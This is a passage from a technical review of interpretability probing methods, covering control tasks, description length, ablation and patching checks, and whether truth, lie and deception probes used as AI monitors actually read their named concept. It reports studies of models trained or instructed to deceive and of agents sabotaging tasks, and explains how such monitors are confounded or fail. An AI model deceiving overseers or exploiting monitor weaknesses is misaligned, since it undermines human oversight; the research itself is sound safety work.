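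Shuffling the labels doesn't show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from information already in the model's input, so this source is easy to overlook. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities from the vectors that language models produce for their names. With an MLP probe on BERT, the average error was 48% lower than with shuffled coordinates, so BERT's vectors contain some geographic information. But the reduction was 67% with Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. A reduction as large as BERT's therefore doesn't require a network that processes sentences. Word2Vec was trained on far more text than BERT, though, so BERT's own input embeddings would be a fairer baseline.

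### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang designed a check on the probe's capacity. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, keeping each tag about as common as before. "Love", for example, might become a preposition in every sentence. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these tags, and tested it on new sentences.

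No knowledge of grammar helps with this control task. The probe has to work out from *h* which word it is looking at and remember that word's tag. If a word never occurred in the training sentences, it can only guess. Hewitt and Liang define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They ran the comparison on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using about 40,000 training sentences, mostly newspaper text. These are the results for its first layer, in per cent:

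| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Accuracy alone does not distinguish the probes. But the large MLP could learn almost any arbitrary labelling of words from these activations, so its 97.3% would be unsurprising even if ELMo had no representation of parts of speech. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reduce this ability. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 reduced it a lot and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by 0.1 points.

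Low selectivity means that the probe could have memorised the real tags, not that it did, so its accuracy can't show whether it memorised them. Hewitt and Liang don't always prefer the most selective probe, however. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, the large MLP got 92.3% and a simpler probe got 89.0%, although the MLP scored slightly higher on the control task than on the real one. They concluded that a simple probe misses some of ELMo's information about syntax, and that a researcher might reasonably choose the MLP and constrain it.

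The check also changes how the layers of a network compare. Several studies had found that ELMo's first layer is better than its second for part-of-speech tagging, and Hewitt and Liang's linear probes were also more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%). But selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the word vectors, which makes it easier for a probe to identify words and use them as a shortcut. The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may therefore reflect the shortcut rather than a better representation of parts of speech.

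They also included a null control, an untrained network that mixed ELMo's learned word vectors at random. A linear probe on it reached 96.3% accuracy, almost as high as on the second layer. Its selectivity was 20.6, lower than on either trained layer, so a selectivity of 20 points doesn't require any learned processing of context. Random tags are unrelated to anything that words of the same class have in common, including endings such as "-ly", so a probe that relies on those endings would look selective too. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) state in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That claim is too strong unless the researcher has also ruled out the word vectors as the source of the selectivity.

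### When the more accurate probe is less informative

Suppose two probes read the same layer (the figures are invented). The small probe tags 94% of words correctly and scores 60% on the control task, while the large probe scores 96% on both tasks. Always guessing the most common tag would score 20% on either task.

If a probe has memorised the labels for a share *m* of the words in the test sentences and guesses the rest, its control accuracy is

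m + 0.2 × (1 − m)

This gives *m* = 0.5 for the small probe and *m* = 0.95 for the large one. Now suppose that the layer contains nothing except the identity of each word, so that memorising is all a probe can do on the real task as well. Remembering a word's usual tag is right 95% of the time, because some words, such as "love", change their tag from one sentence to another. The accuracy on the real task would then be

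0.95 × m + 0.2 × (1 − m)

or 57.5% for the small probe and about 91% for the large one. The small probe's 94% is 36.5 points higher than memorising could explain. The large probe's 96% is less than 5 points higher. The large probe is more accurate, but most of its accuracy would have been there if the layer had done nothing except pass the words along.

The calculation assumes that a probe memorises real tags only as well as random ones. Real tags are probably easier to memorise, because similar words often share them. The small probe's 36.5 points may therefore come partly from similarities between word vectors. Training a probe on the word vectors alone would show how many of the points do.

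### The information-theoretic objection

Tiago Pimentel and his colleagues think that restraining the probe is a mistake. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from the question of how much information a representation *R* contains about a tag *T*. Information theory has a standard measure of this, the mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

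*H(T)* is the uncertainty, in bits, about a word's tag before seeing the word's representation, and *H(T | R)* is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute *H(T | R)* directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy is never below it, so subtracting the cross-entropy from *H(T)* gives a lower bound on the information the representation contains about the tag. For English text, *H(T)* was 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so BERT's vectors contain an estimated 3.38 bits or more of information about the tag.

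A probe with lower cross-entropy gives a tighter bound, so on this view deliberately choosing a weaker probe only makes the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues also reject the distinction between the representation encoding the structure and the probe learning the task, arguing that the two are no different in terms of information. They add that control tasks penalise memorisation for no good reason, since knowing a language includes memorising many words.

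They point out an awkward consequence of this argument themselves. BERT almost certainly gives a different vector to every word in every sentence, so in principle someone could recover the sentence from the vectors. We therefore know, before training any probe, that the vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. The same is true of a network with random weights, provided its vectors are all different too. So when researchers claim that training gave a network a representation of something, they can't be referring to mutual information.

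Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show that a probe can recover less information than the vectors contain. They compared BERT with fastText, which, like Word2Vec, gives each word one fixed vector. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information as fastText's, because a BERT vector determines which word it represents, and the word determines the fastText vector. But in six of eleven languages, the probes recovered slightly less from BERT. In Turkish, for example, the remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data. They conclude that the field should study how easily a probe can extract information, but leave the definition of "easily" to others.

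The objection therefore holds only for the claim that the information is present. The best available probe is the right instrument for testing that claim, and the control task adds little. A researcher who claims that the network has made the information accessible has to state the probe's limits, because they are part of what "accessible" means.

### Measuring effort with description length

Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a way to measure ease of extraction. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label *y* a probability of *p(y | x)* for each vector *x*, an efficient code needs

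L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits for all the labels. A confident, accurate probe makes the message short. But Bob doesn't have the probe at first, and its cost has to count too. As *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) explains in an appendix, there are two ways to count it. With the variational code, Alice sends the probe itself. With the online code, she sends the labels in blocks, and both of them retrain the probe after each block on everything sent so far.

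Suppose there are 1,000 labels with two equally likely values, so sending them without a probe takes 1,000 bits. On one layer, the probe does no better than chance for the first 100 labels, then assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct value of each remaining label. Each of those 900 labels takes −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, and the whole message takes about 237 bits. On another layer, the probe needs 500 labels to reach the same accuracy, and the message takes about 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the property is much easier to learn from the first layer.

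The online code also penalises memorisation, because a probe that learns each word's label separately needs extra bits for new words that a probe with a general rule doesn't need. Voita and Titov report that description lengths are more stable than accuracies. The lengths still depend on the type of probe and how it is trained, so they can be used to compare layers under one set-up but have no absolute meaning. They also don't separate the representation's contribution from the input's, because a word vector that makes the tag easy to learn also gives a short description length.

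### Control accuracy depends on the network too

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested that assumption almost by accident. Their method has no separate classifier. They give GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a sentence and a word from it, and train a prefix of up to 200 artificial tokens that gets the model to output the word's tag. They compared this with ordinary probes, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The figures are accuracies in per cent, except for selectivity, which is in points:

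| Method | Tagging, trained | Control task, trained | Selectivity, trained | Tagging, random | Control task, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The two checks contradict each other. Prompting has the worst selectivity of the three methods because it learns arbitrary tags so well. But on the random network, it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), which suggests that it learns almost nothing by itself.

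Li and colleagues resolve this by looking at the control task on the random network. Control accuracy fell from 74.48% on the trained network to 7.66% on the random one for prompting, and from 69.58% to 45.71% for the MLP probe. If it measured only the method's own capacity, it would have been the same on both networks. Training had made words easier to tell apart, and all three methods relied on that.

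This weakens the case for treating selectivity as a property of the probe alone. It matters less for Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers, because they had already explained the difference by how easily a probe can identify words in each layer. A researcher who uses selectivity to choose between probes should hold the network and layer fixed. One who compares layers should report accuracy on both the linguistic task and the control task, since the difference between the two doesn't show which one changed.

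Prompting's low score on the random network may not be good evidence that the method would add nothing of its own on a trained one. The MLP probe got 47.89% on the random network, so the activations did contain usable information about the words, which prompting failed to extract. Li and colleagues suggest that the prefix works by steering the network's own processing, which noise would disrupt. If so, the low score shows only that prompting breaks on a random network.

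Control tasks are still in use, and Barez and colleagues put them first in their list of standards for probing studies. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) give a good example of adapting the idea to a different shortcut in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They saved the activations of two language models while the models reasoned step by step, and copied each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. A linear probe learned to predict which copies led to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning did so more often, so a probe could do well merely by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning.

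They therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position but removes any other link between activations and labels. They scored the probes by how often a successful activation gets a higher score than an unsuccessful one, where chance is 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average over 25 tasks was 0.84 with the real labels and 0.55 with the shuffled ones, so position explains little of that result. A control that assigned a random label to each word would not have tested whether the probes relied on position.

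### Encoded but unused

None of these checks shows that the network uses the property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data where a property such as verb tense was no help in choosing the answer. Probes could still recover the property from the trained networks with accuracy well above chance. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors, which carry tense and grammatical number whether or not the task needs them. In artificial tasks, the networks even retained properties that varied randomly with respect to the answer.

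The study tests whether probing can show that a model uses a property, in a case where the answer is already known. The researchers made the property useless for the task, but the probe's accuracy alone would have suggested that it was useful.

Amnesic probing is the best-known intervention for testing whether a model uses a property that a probe can read. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) removed a property from BERT's activations and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. They removed it with iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear probe, deletes the directions it uses, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe beats chance. They compared the decline in word prediction with the decline from deleting the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much BERT depended on that property.

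### Refitting the probe after an ablation

Many studies use a shortcut. They delete only the direction of a single probe, a step known as ablation, and skip the repetition. If *w* is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new activations are

h′ = h − (h·w)w

Barez and colleagues define amnesic probing with essentially this formula. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested whether applying it removes the property. He trained small networks of five architectures on tasks where the right answer is a running state, such as whether the number of 1s so far in a string is odd or even (the parity task). He then deleted the probe's direction and trained a new probe on the result. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's, so a linear probe could still read the property after the deletion.

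Suppose a layer stores a property *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves (0, *y*). The network's accuracy then collapses if its later steps read the first copy, but stays the same if they read the second. In both cases, a new probe can easily find *y* in the second copy.

A small drop in a network's accuracy after deleting the probe's direction doesn't show that the property is unimportant. On the parity task and one other, the deletion lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%. But the property was the answer itself, and it was most readable in the last layer, from which the network computes its answer, so an accurate network has to use it there.

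Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection, deleting up to 100 of the 128 dimensions. In nine of the ten combinations of architecture and task, the networks lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced that accuracy by at most 4%.

He argues that a large drop after deleting a single direction is also uninformative. This is right if the drop is meant to show that the network needs the property, because the deletion didn't remove the property. On a third task, counting how deeply brackets are nested, deleting the direction reduced accuracy by about a third, but a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. However, Jiang found that deleting random directions with the same variance caused no such drop. Given that control, the drop does show that the network was using something along the deleted direction, which is a weaker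 claim than that it needed the property.

Some of Jiang's erasures also fail his own rule for testing necessity. In LSTM networks, a new probe still got 86% on the parity task after 100 deletions, where chance is 50%, even though the networks had lost nearly all their accuracy. He objects to this same pattern in the one-direction version. The problem was worse in the larger pretrained models, where probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. In one small network, the deletion brought linear probes down to chance without reducing the network's accuracy, presumably because the network still encoded the property in a form that no linear probe can read.

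The refitted probe exposes such cases and takes only one extra round of training. Papers should report its accuracy next to every ablation result, along with the damage from deleting an equal number of random directions. For single directions, Jiang also recommends checking how much the activations vary along the probe's direction, because they may vary so little that deleting it changes almost nothing. In a pretrained model on the parity task, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, and the model lost 0.02% of its accuracy when that direction was deleted. Models of that type lost 89% when a whole subspace was deleted.

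### The subspace-patching illusion

Deleting a direction can fail because it removes too little. Replacing the activation along a direction can appear to succeed for the wrong reason. Subspace patching is activation patching restricted to a direction *v* (of length 1), so it copies only the part of the activations that lies along *v*:

h_patched = h + [(h′ − h)·v] v

Here *h* comes from the run under study and *h′* from the other run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023), the patching study that Lin and Liu cite, showed that *v* may not carry the feature that differs between the two inputs, even when the output changes to match the other input.

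A network with three hidden units shows why. For an input *x*, the units are (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output is therefore always *x*, and it comes from the third unit. The first unit also equals *x*, but it doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that changing it would change the output, but it is zero in every normal run.

If we now patch from a run with *x* = 3 into a run with *x* = 1 along *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between the first two units, the activations (1, 0, 1) become (2, 1, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. We would expect the same output if *v* carried *x*. But the third unit, the only one the network really uses, hasn't changed. The patch used the difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is normally silent.

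Patching the two units separately reveals the problem. Copying only the first changes nothing because the output doesn't depend on it, and copying only the second changes nothing because it is zero in both runs. Only patching along *v*, which combines the two units, changes the output. That patch also sets the second unit to 1, a value it never has in normal use, which is another warning sign.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive, desirable explanations, so a researcher who applied it strictly would reject good results. They also attributed the illusions found in real language models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

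The reply doesn't change the arithmetic of the three-unit network, so a successful patch is not enough to show that the network uses the patched direction. The dispute is over how often patches succeed on directions the network doesn't use, and whether a direction that fails the test should be rejected. If part of a direction turns out to be unread or dormant, it makes sense to look for other evidence, such as whether the direction still works on new inputs and whether the patched activations stay within their normal range.

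### Alignment maps that fit random networks

Some researchers make the more ambitious claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. They write down the algorithm's variables and train an alignment map, a function that translates between those variables and the network's activations. They then use the map to replace one variable's value with its value from another input, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange-intervention accuracy. It looks like much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because every test changes the network's activations.

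The map is also trained, though, and has its own capacity to fit data. Most studies have used linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, and under reasonable assumptions, some map can align any network with any algorithm. They also trained flexible maps on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The random models can't do this, but the maps reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%.

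The reason is close to Pimentel and colleagues' argument about BERT. If every input produces different activations, the activations determine the input, and a flexible enough function can compute from them anything that could be computed from the input. A large probe can therefore learn the task itself, and a flexible alignment map can carry out the algorithm in place of the network.

How strongly a high interchange-intervention accuracy supports a claim depends on the kind of map that produced it. A linear map has far less freedom than a nonlinear one, but using it assumes that the network stores the algorithm's variables linearly, which may be false. If a researcher needs a more flexible map, the obvious null control is to train the same kind of map on copies of the network with random weights.

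## Checking that a probe reads the concept it is named for

A probe can pass every check so far and still be named for the wrong concept, because the labels in its training data may fit several concepts equally well. If the probe is selective, does much better on the trained network than on random copies, and reads a direction that the network uses, then it responds to something real in the model, but that could be any of the concepts that fit the labels.

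Probes for truth, lying and deception are a good test case because researchers have proposed them as monitors for AI systems. A truth probe should separate true statements from false ones. A lie detector should flag statements the model believes are false, so it should ignore honest mistakes. A deception probe should flag attempts to mislead, even when every statement in them is true.

Most studies of these probes report the AUROC (or AUC), which is how often the probe ranks an honest text and a dishonest one in the right order. Random ranking scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair in the wrong order scores 0.

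### Early doubts

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements. Levinstein and Herrmann soon tested these probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the probes misclassified even negated versions of their training statements. A truth probe must label "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is not in France" false. If a probe instead responds to how often the two names occur together, it would give both sentences the same label.

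Contrast-consistent search was designed to avoid human labels. It looks for a classifier whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, since a model's knowledge should be consistent in this way. But a classifier can meet this condition even if its answers have nothing to do with truth. For example, it could give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 whenever a question mentions a city, and do the reverse otherwise.

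In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features can meet the consistency requirement of contrast-consistent search. In their experiments, unsupervised methods seemed to find whichever feature was most prominent. The researchers also expected later unsupervised methods to have trouble telling a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

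### When two labels coincide

Supervised probes have a similar problem if two possible labels always agree in the training data. Suppose a researcher tells a model to be honest or deceptive and records its statements:

| | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Honest instruction | An ordinary honest answer | An honest mistake |
| Deceptive instruction | The truth, told against the instruction | An instructed lie |

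If the training set contains only ordinary honest answers and instructed lies, "the statement is true" and "the instruction was honest" are the same label. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, let *i* be 1 for an honest instruction and 0 for a deceptive one, and suppose the probe's score is

s = a × t + b × i

Honest answers then score *a + b* and instructed lies score 0, so any positive *a* and *b* separate them perfectly. In the other two cells, the truth told against instructions scores *a* and the honest mistake scores *b*. As a truth detector, the probe gets an AUROC of 1 on these two cells if *a* is larger and 0 if *b* is larger. Which is larger depends on how the model encodes the two properties and how the researcher fits the probe, so the labels alone don't determine it.

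A test set therefore needs both true and false statements under each of the two instructions. Comparing true and false statements under the same instruction shows whether the probe responds to truth, and comparing statements with the same truth value under different instructions shows whether it responds to the instruction.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated the ambiguity with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should report the bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. If a probe is trained only on allies, the true bit and the required answer are identical throughout its training data. They are always opposite with rivals, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the required answer must add up to 1 when it is tested on rivals.

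Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it deceived every rival. At the last layer, a truth probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so a linear probe could still read the truth from them. The first probe's low score therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled cases of deception, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The prompt also contained the bit, and the probe may have read a retained copy of it. The coincidence doesn't always cause a reversal, either. Probes trained on allies had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. The experiment does show that a score below chance isn't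 enough to conclude that a model no longer represents the truth.

Retraining a probe for each condition can create the same false impression. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals. When he trained a new probe on allies for each variant, the AUROCs on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. When he used one fixed probe, they ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. On the variant with the largest gap, both probes were perfect on allies, but the retrained probe scored 0.080 on rivals and the fixed one scored 0.986. A fixed probe isn't always better, though. When the model had to work out the bit, probes carried over from the original game scored as low as 0.282, while retrained ones reached 1.000.

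### Falsehoods told in character

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes follow the model's usual beliefs or those of a character. They asked three models factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept only questions that every model answered correctly as the assistant and wrongly in character, which left 8,916 responses.

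They evaluated eight earlier linear probes and a version of one of them that they had adapted to chat. On Llama 3.3 70B, six of the nine had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a character prompt, so a probe could do well by detecting which prompt was used. They therefore ran the probes again with both answers after the same character prompt, which is the comparison within one row of the table.

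| What the probe's training data contrasts | Separate prompts, Llama 3.3 70B | Same prompt, Llama 3.3 70B | Same prompt, Gemma 3 27B | Same prompt, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.934 | 0.955 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.668 | 0.215 |
| Role-play with a motive to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.751 | 0.838 |
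| Honest and dishonest instructions before the same facts | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.613 | 0.607 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest and deceptive replies | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.595 | 0.171 |
| The new probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.900 | 0.988 |

Only one of the earlier probes held up on all three models. Its training data paired true and false replies to the same prompt, so the system prompt did not help predict the labels and the probe had to use the reply. Most of the other probes got worse when the prompts no longer differed between true and false replies, and some fell below chance.

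To find out what the probes were reading instead, von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets in which truth conflicts with another property. In the first, the false answer is the more probable continuation. In the second, the model plays a character who privately holds the false belief. In the third, the true answer disobeys an instruction. For example, the model is told to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is correct but ignores the format, and "[11]", which follows the format but is incorrect. On Llama, eight of the nine probes scored below 0.4 on this third dataset, meaning they ranked obedient wrong answers above disobedient right ones. The ninth scored 0.956, but it ranked the character answers backwards in the original test.

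Obedience doesn't fully explain the probes' failures with characters. On Llama, the probe trained on paired replies scored only 0.032 on the bracket test, even though it did well when both answers followed the same character prompt. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special datasets but scored 0.171 with the shared prompt. Other confounders must be involved, as the paper acknowledges.

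The new probe's training data includes questions that come with an order to give the wrong answer. The labels depend only on whether the answer is correct, so an obedient answer can be labeled false. The probe's success on the three special tests is unsurprising, because von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to break those links. Its results with the characters are better evidence, because its training data included no characters. But it did worse on some characters than the averages suggest. On Gemma 3, for example, it scored 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

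### Honest texts that look deceptive

The opposite check uses texts that share the surface features of deception but don't mislead anyone. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about human-like misbehaviour in AI often go beyond their evidence. To support this, they tested two published deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B. One was built from instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the other from role-play in which a character has a reason to lie.

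Gupta and colleagues labelled all their texts honest, so any that the probe flagged were false positives. In some, the model was sarcastic or played a game called "Wrong Answers Only". In others, it spoke as a medieval peasant or as an alien new to Earth. The rest reused lies from the role-play data, but now the model was an actor reciting the line, a translator, or a writing assistant paraphrasing it.

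Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the sarcastic texts, the game answers, the recited lines and a set of counterfactual texts. They flagged fewer than 36% of the alien texts, paraphrases and translations. The role-play probe flagged 96% of the peasant's statements, while the instruction probe flagged 4%.

These results count strongly against the name "deceptive intent". They are less of a problem for the name "falsehood", because a falsehood probe should flag sarcasm and wrong answers in a game. The low rate for the alien may not be a success, since the paper's sample reply correctly names Russia as the largest country. The recited lines are the most informative, because the probes flagged an actor's lie far more often than a translated or paraphrased one. The deceptive content alone therefore can't explain the scores. The acting frame may have contributed, though the three tasks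 also differ in wording. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these probes under the tested conditions.

They recommend matching the positive and negative examples on topic, length, tone and style, and adding negatives that contain the cues the probe is suspected of relying on. For a probe of deceptive intent, the negatives should include false but non-deceptive outputs, such as hallucinations. If the probe doesn't flag these, that would be evidence of discriminant validity (that the probe doesn't also measure neighbouring concepts).

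The two studies give opposite labels to a falsehood told in character. Von Klinski and colleagues call it a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an assistant and could mislead a user, whatever the model's reason for saying it. Gupta and colleagues call it honest because the model is openly playing a part. A probe that flags the medieval physician's statement as a lie is therefore right in the first study and wrong in the second. Both definitions are defensible, but a paper that reports a "lie detector" has to choose one before anyone can count the detector's errors.

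### One deception probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues tested how much the researcher's choices affect a deception probe's performance. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the facts that followed them, the layer and the tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

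They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and partial truths, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. A probe built from a standard pair of instructions had a mean AUC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation data, reached 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the mean to 0.797.

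The larger gain is partly an effect of selection, because the best of many probes on a dataset will be partly lucky, but some of it is real. When Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial data with a known type of deception, the matching probe was among the top three for 8 of 16 types, compared with about three types expected by chance. So choosing a probe for a known threat seems worthwhile, but a probe's name doesn't reliably indicate which type of deception it detects best.

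Natarajan and colleagues conclude that such probes detect intent rather than content, but the analysis of variance doesn't establish this. It shows that the wording of the instructions matters most, which would also be true of a probe that only recognised instructions. Jayabahu found that probes could distinguish honest from deceptive instructions even when the responses gave no answer that could be true or false.

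In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allow it to leave out damaging facts. The model answers a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react when the model departs from what its role calls for. That would fit the bracket test, where most probes ranked obedient answers above true ones. It might also help explain why the standard probe scored 0.374, below chance, on a dataset that pressures models to lie about facts.

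### Measuring what surface features can do

Researchers can't anticipate every confounder, so it helps to measure how well superficial features predict the label. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, describes a thorough surface baseline for a different kind of probe, one meant to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions in training. He trains the same type of classifier on features that can't reflect the model's memory of those questions. They are the average of the token embeddings, short character sequences, simple counts such as length and punctuation, and the probabilities that an independent language model gives the text. He then defines, for layer *ℓ*,

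excess separability = accuracy of the probe at layer ℓ − accuracy of the surface classifier

where accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. A deception probe could use the same baseline.

Adding useless features to a surface-feature baseline can make a probe look better by increasing its excess, which is the probe's accuracy minus the baseline's. In simulations where there was nothing to detect, Braun compared the highest excess over all layers with what shuffled labels would give. The rate of false alarms rose from 3% with 96 surface features to 99% with 1,200. With the same number of examples, a classifier is worse at picking out the useful features from a larger set, so the baseline's accuracy fell from 65% to 57% and the excess grew.

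Braun compares layers with one another, using weights that add up to zero so that the surface term cancels. This suits his question of how the signal changes with depth. It would not show whether a probe reads deception or role-play, since either could grow stronger in later layers. A test set on which surface classifiers of several sizes do no better than chance is more useful for checking what a probe reads. Such a set makes subtraction unnecessary, although it can still contain confounders that those classifiers miss.

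### Where probes generalise

Some probes do carry over to new settings. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), a simple truth probe beat two baselines on seven of eight test sets from tasks absent from its training data. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with probes trained on one task each. Their directions mostly differed, and a probe transferred to another task only when its direction aligned with that of the other task's probe. But the paper counts cosines below 0.5 (angles above 60 degrees) as near-orthogonal. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions typically have cosines of around 0.02, so some of these probes' directions may be more similar than the title suggests.

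The strongest recent result is in *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tested falsehood probes on AI agents that sabotage their tasks. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe for each agent caught more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. For one large agent, the lead was 25 to 28 percentage points. When measured by AUROC, the gap was smaller, and the probes led for two of the three largest models. The paper's largest training set had 152,980 examples, while Natarajan and colleagues used about 200 facts per dataset.

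But an average can hide poor performance on the cases that matter most. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a lie detector had an overall AUC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. More than 90% of the deceptive responses in the test data came from models that had been told to deceive. The AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00 on those responses, but between 0.53 and 0.72 on spontaneous deception. Good results on instructed lies therefore can't justify using a probe to catch unprompted ones.

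The evidence a probe needs depends on its name:

| Name | Should flag | Should not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood probe | False statements under any instruction or persona | True statements, even improbable or disobedient ones |
| Lie detector | Falsehoods that contradict what the model believes | Honest mistakes |
| Deception probe | Attempts to mislead, including with true statements | Sarcasm, recitals and open games |

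For a lie detector, the researcher also has to establish what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a harmless prompt. This removes most honest mistakes. A correct answer can still be a lucky guess, but asking the question several times would catch many of those. Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model is trying to achieve, which a correct answer under another prompt doesn't show. A probe that has passed only the tests for falsehood should be called a falsehood probe, as in *Telling FIBS*, even if its developers hope it will detect deception.

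## Checking that sparse autoencoder features come from the model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, unlike a probe, which is named after labels that a person chose. This is much of its appeal. But an SAE has its own weights and training objective, so its latents may come from the text, the network's architecture or the SAE's random initialization, even though researchers often treat them as a list of the concepts that the model itself uses.

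### The equations and the usual inference

For an activation vector *h* and *m* latents, the encoder and decoder compute

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

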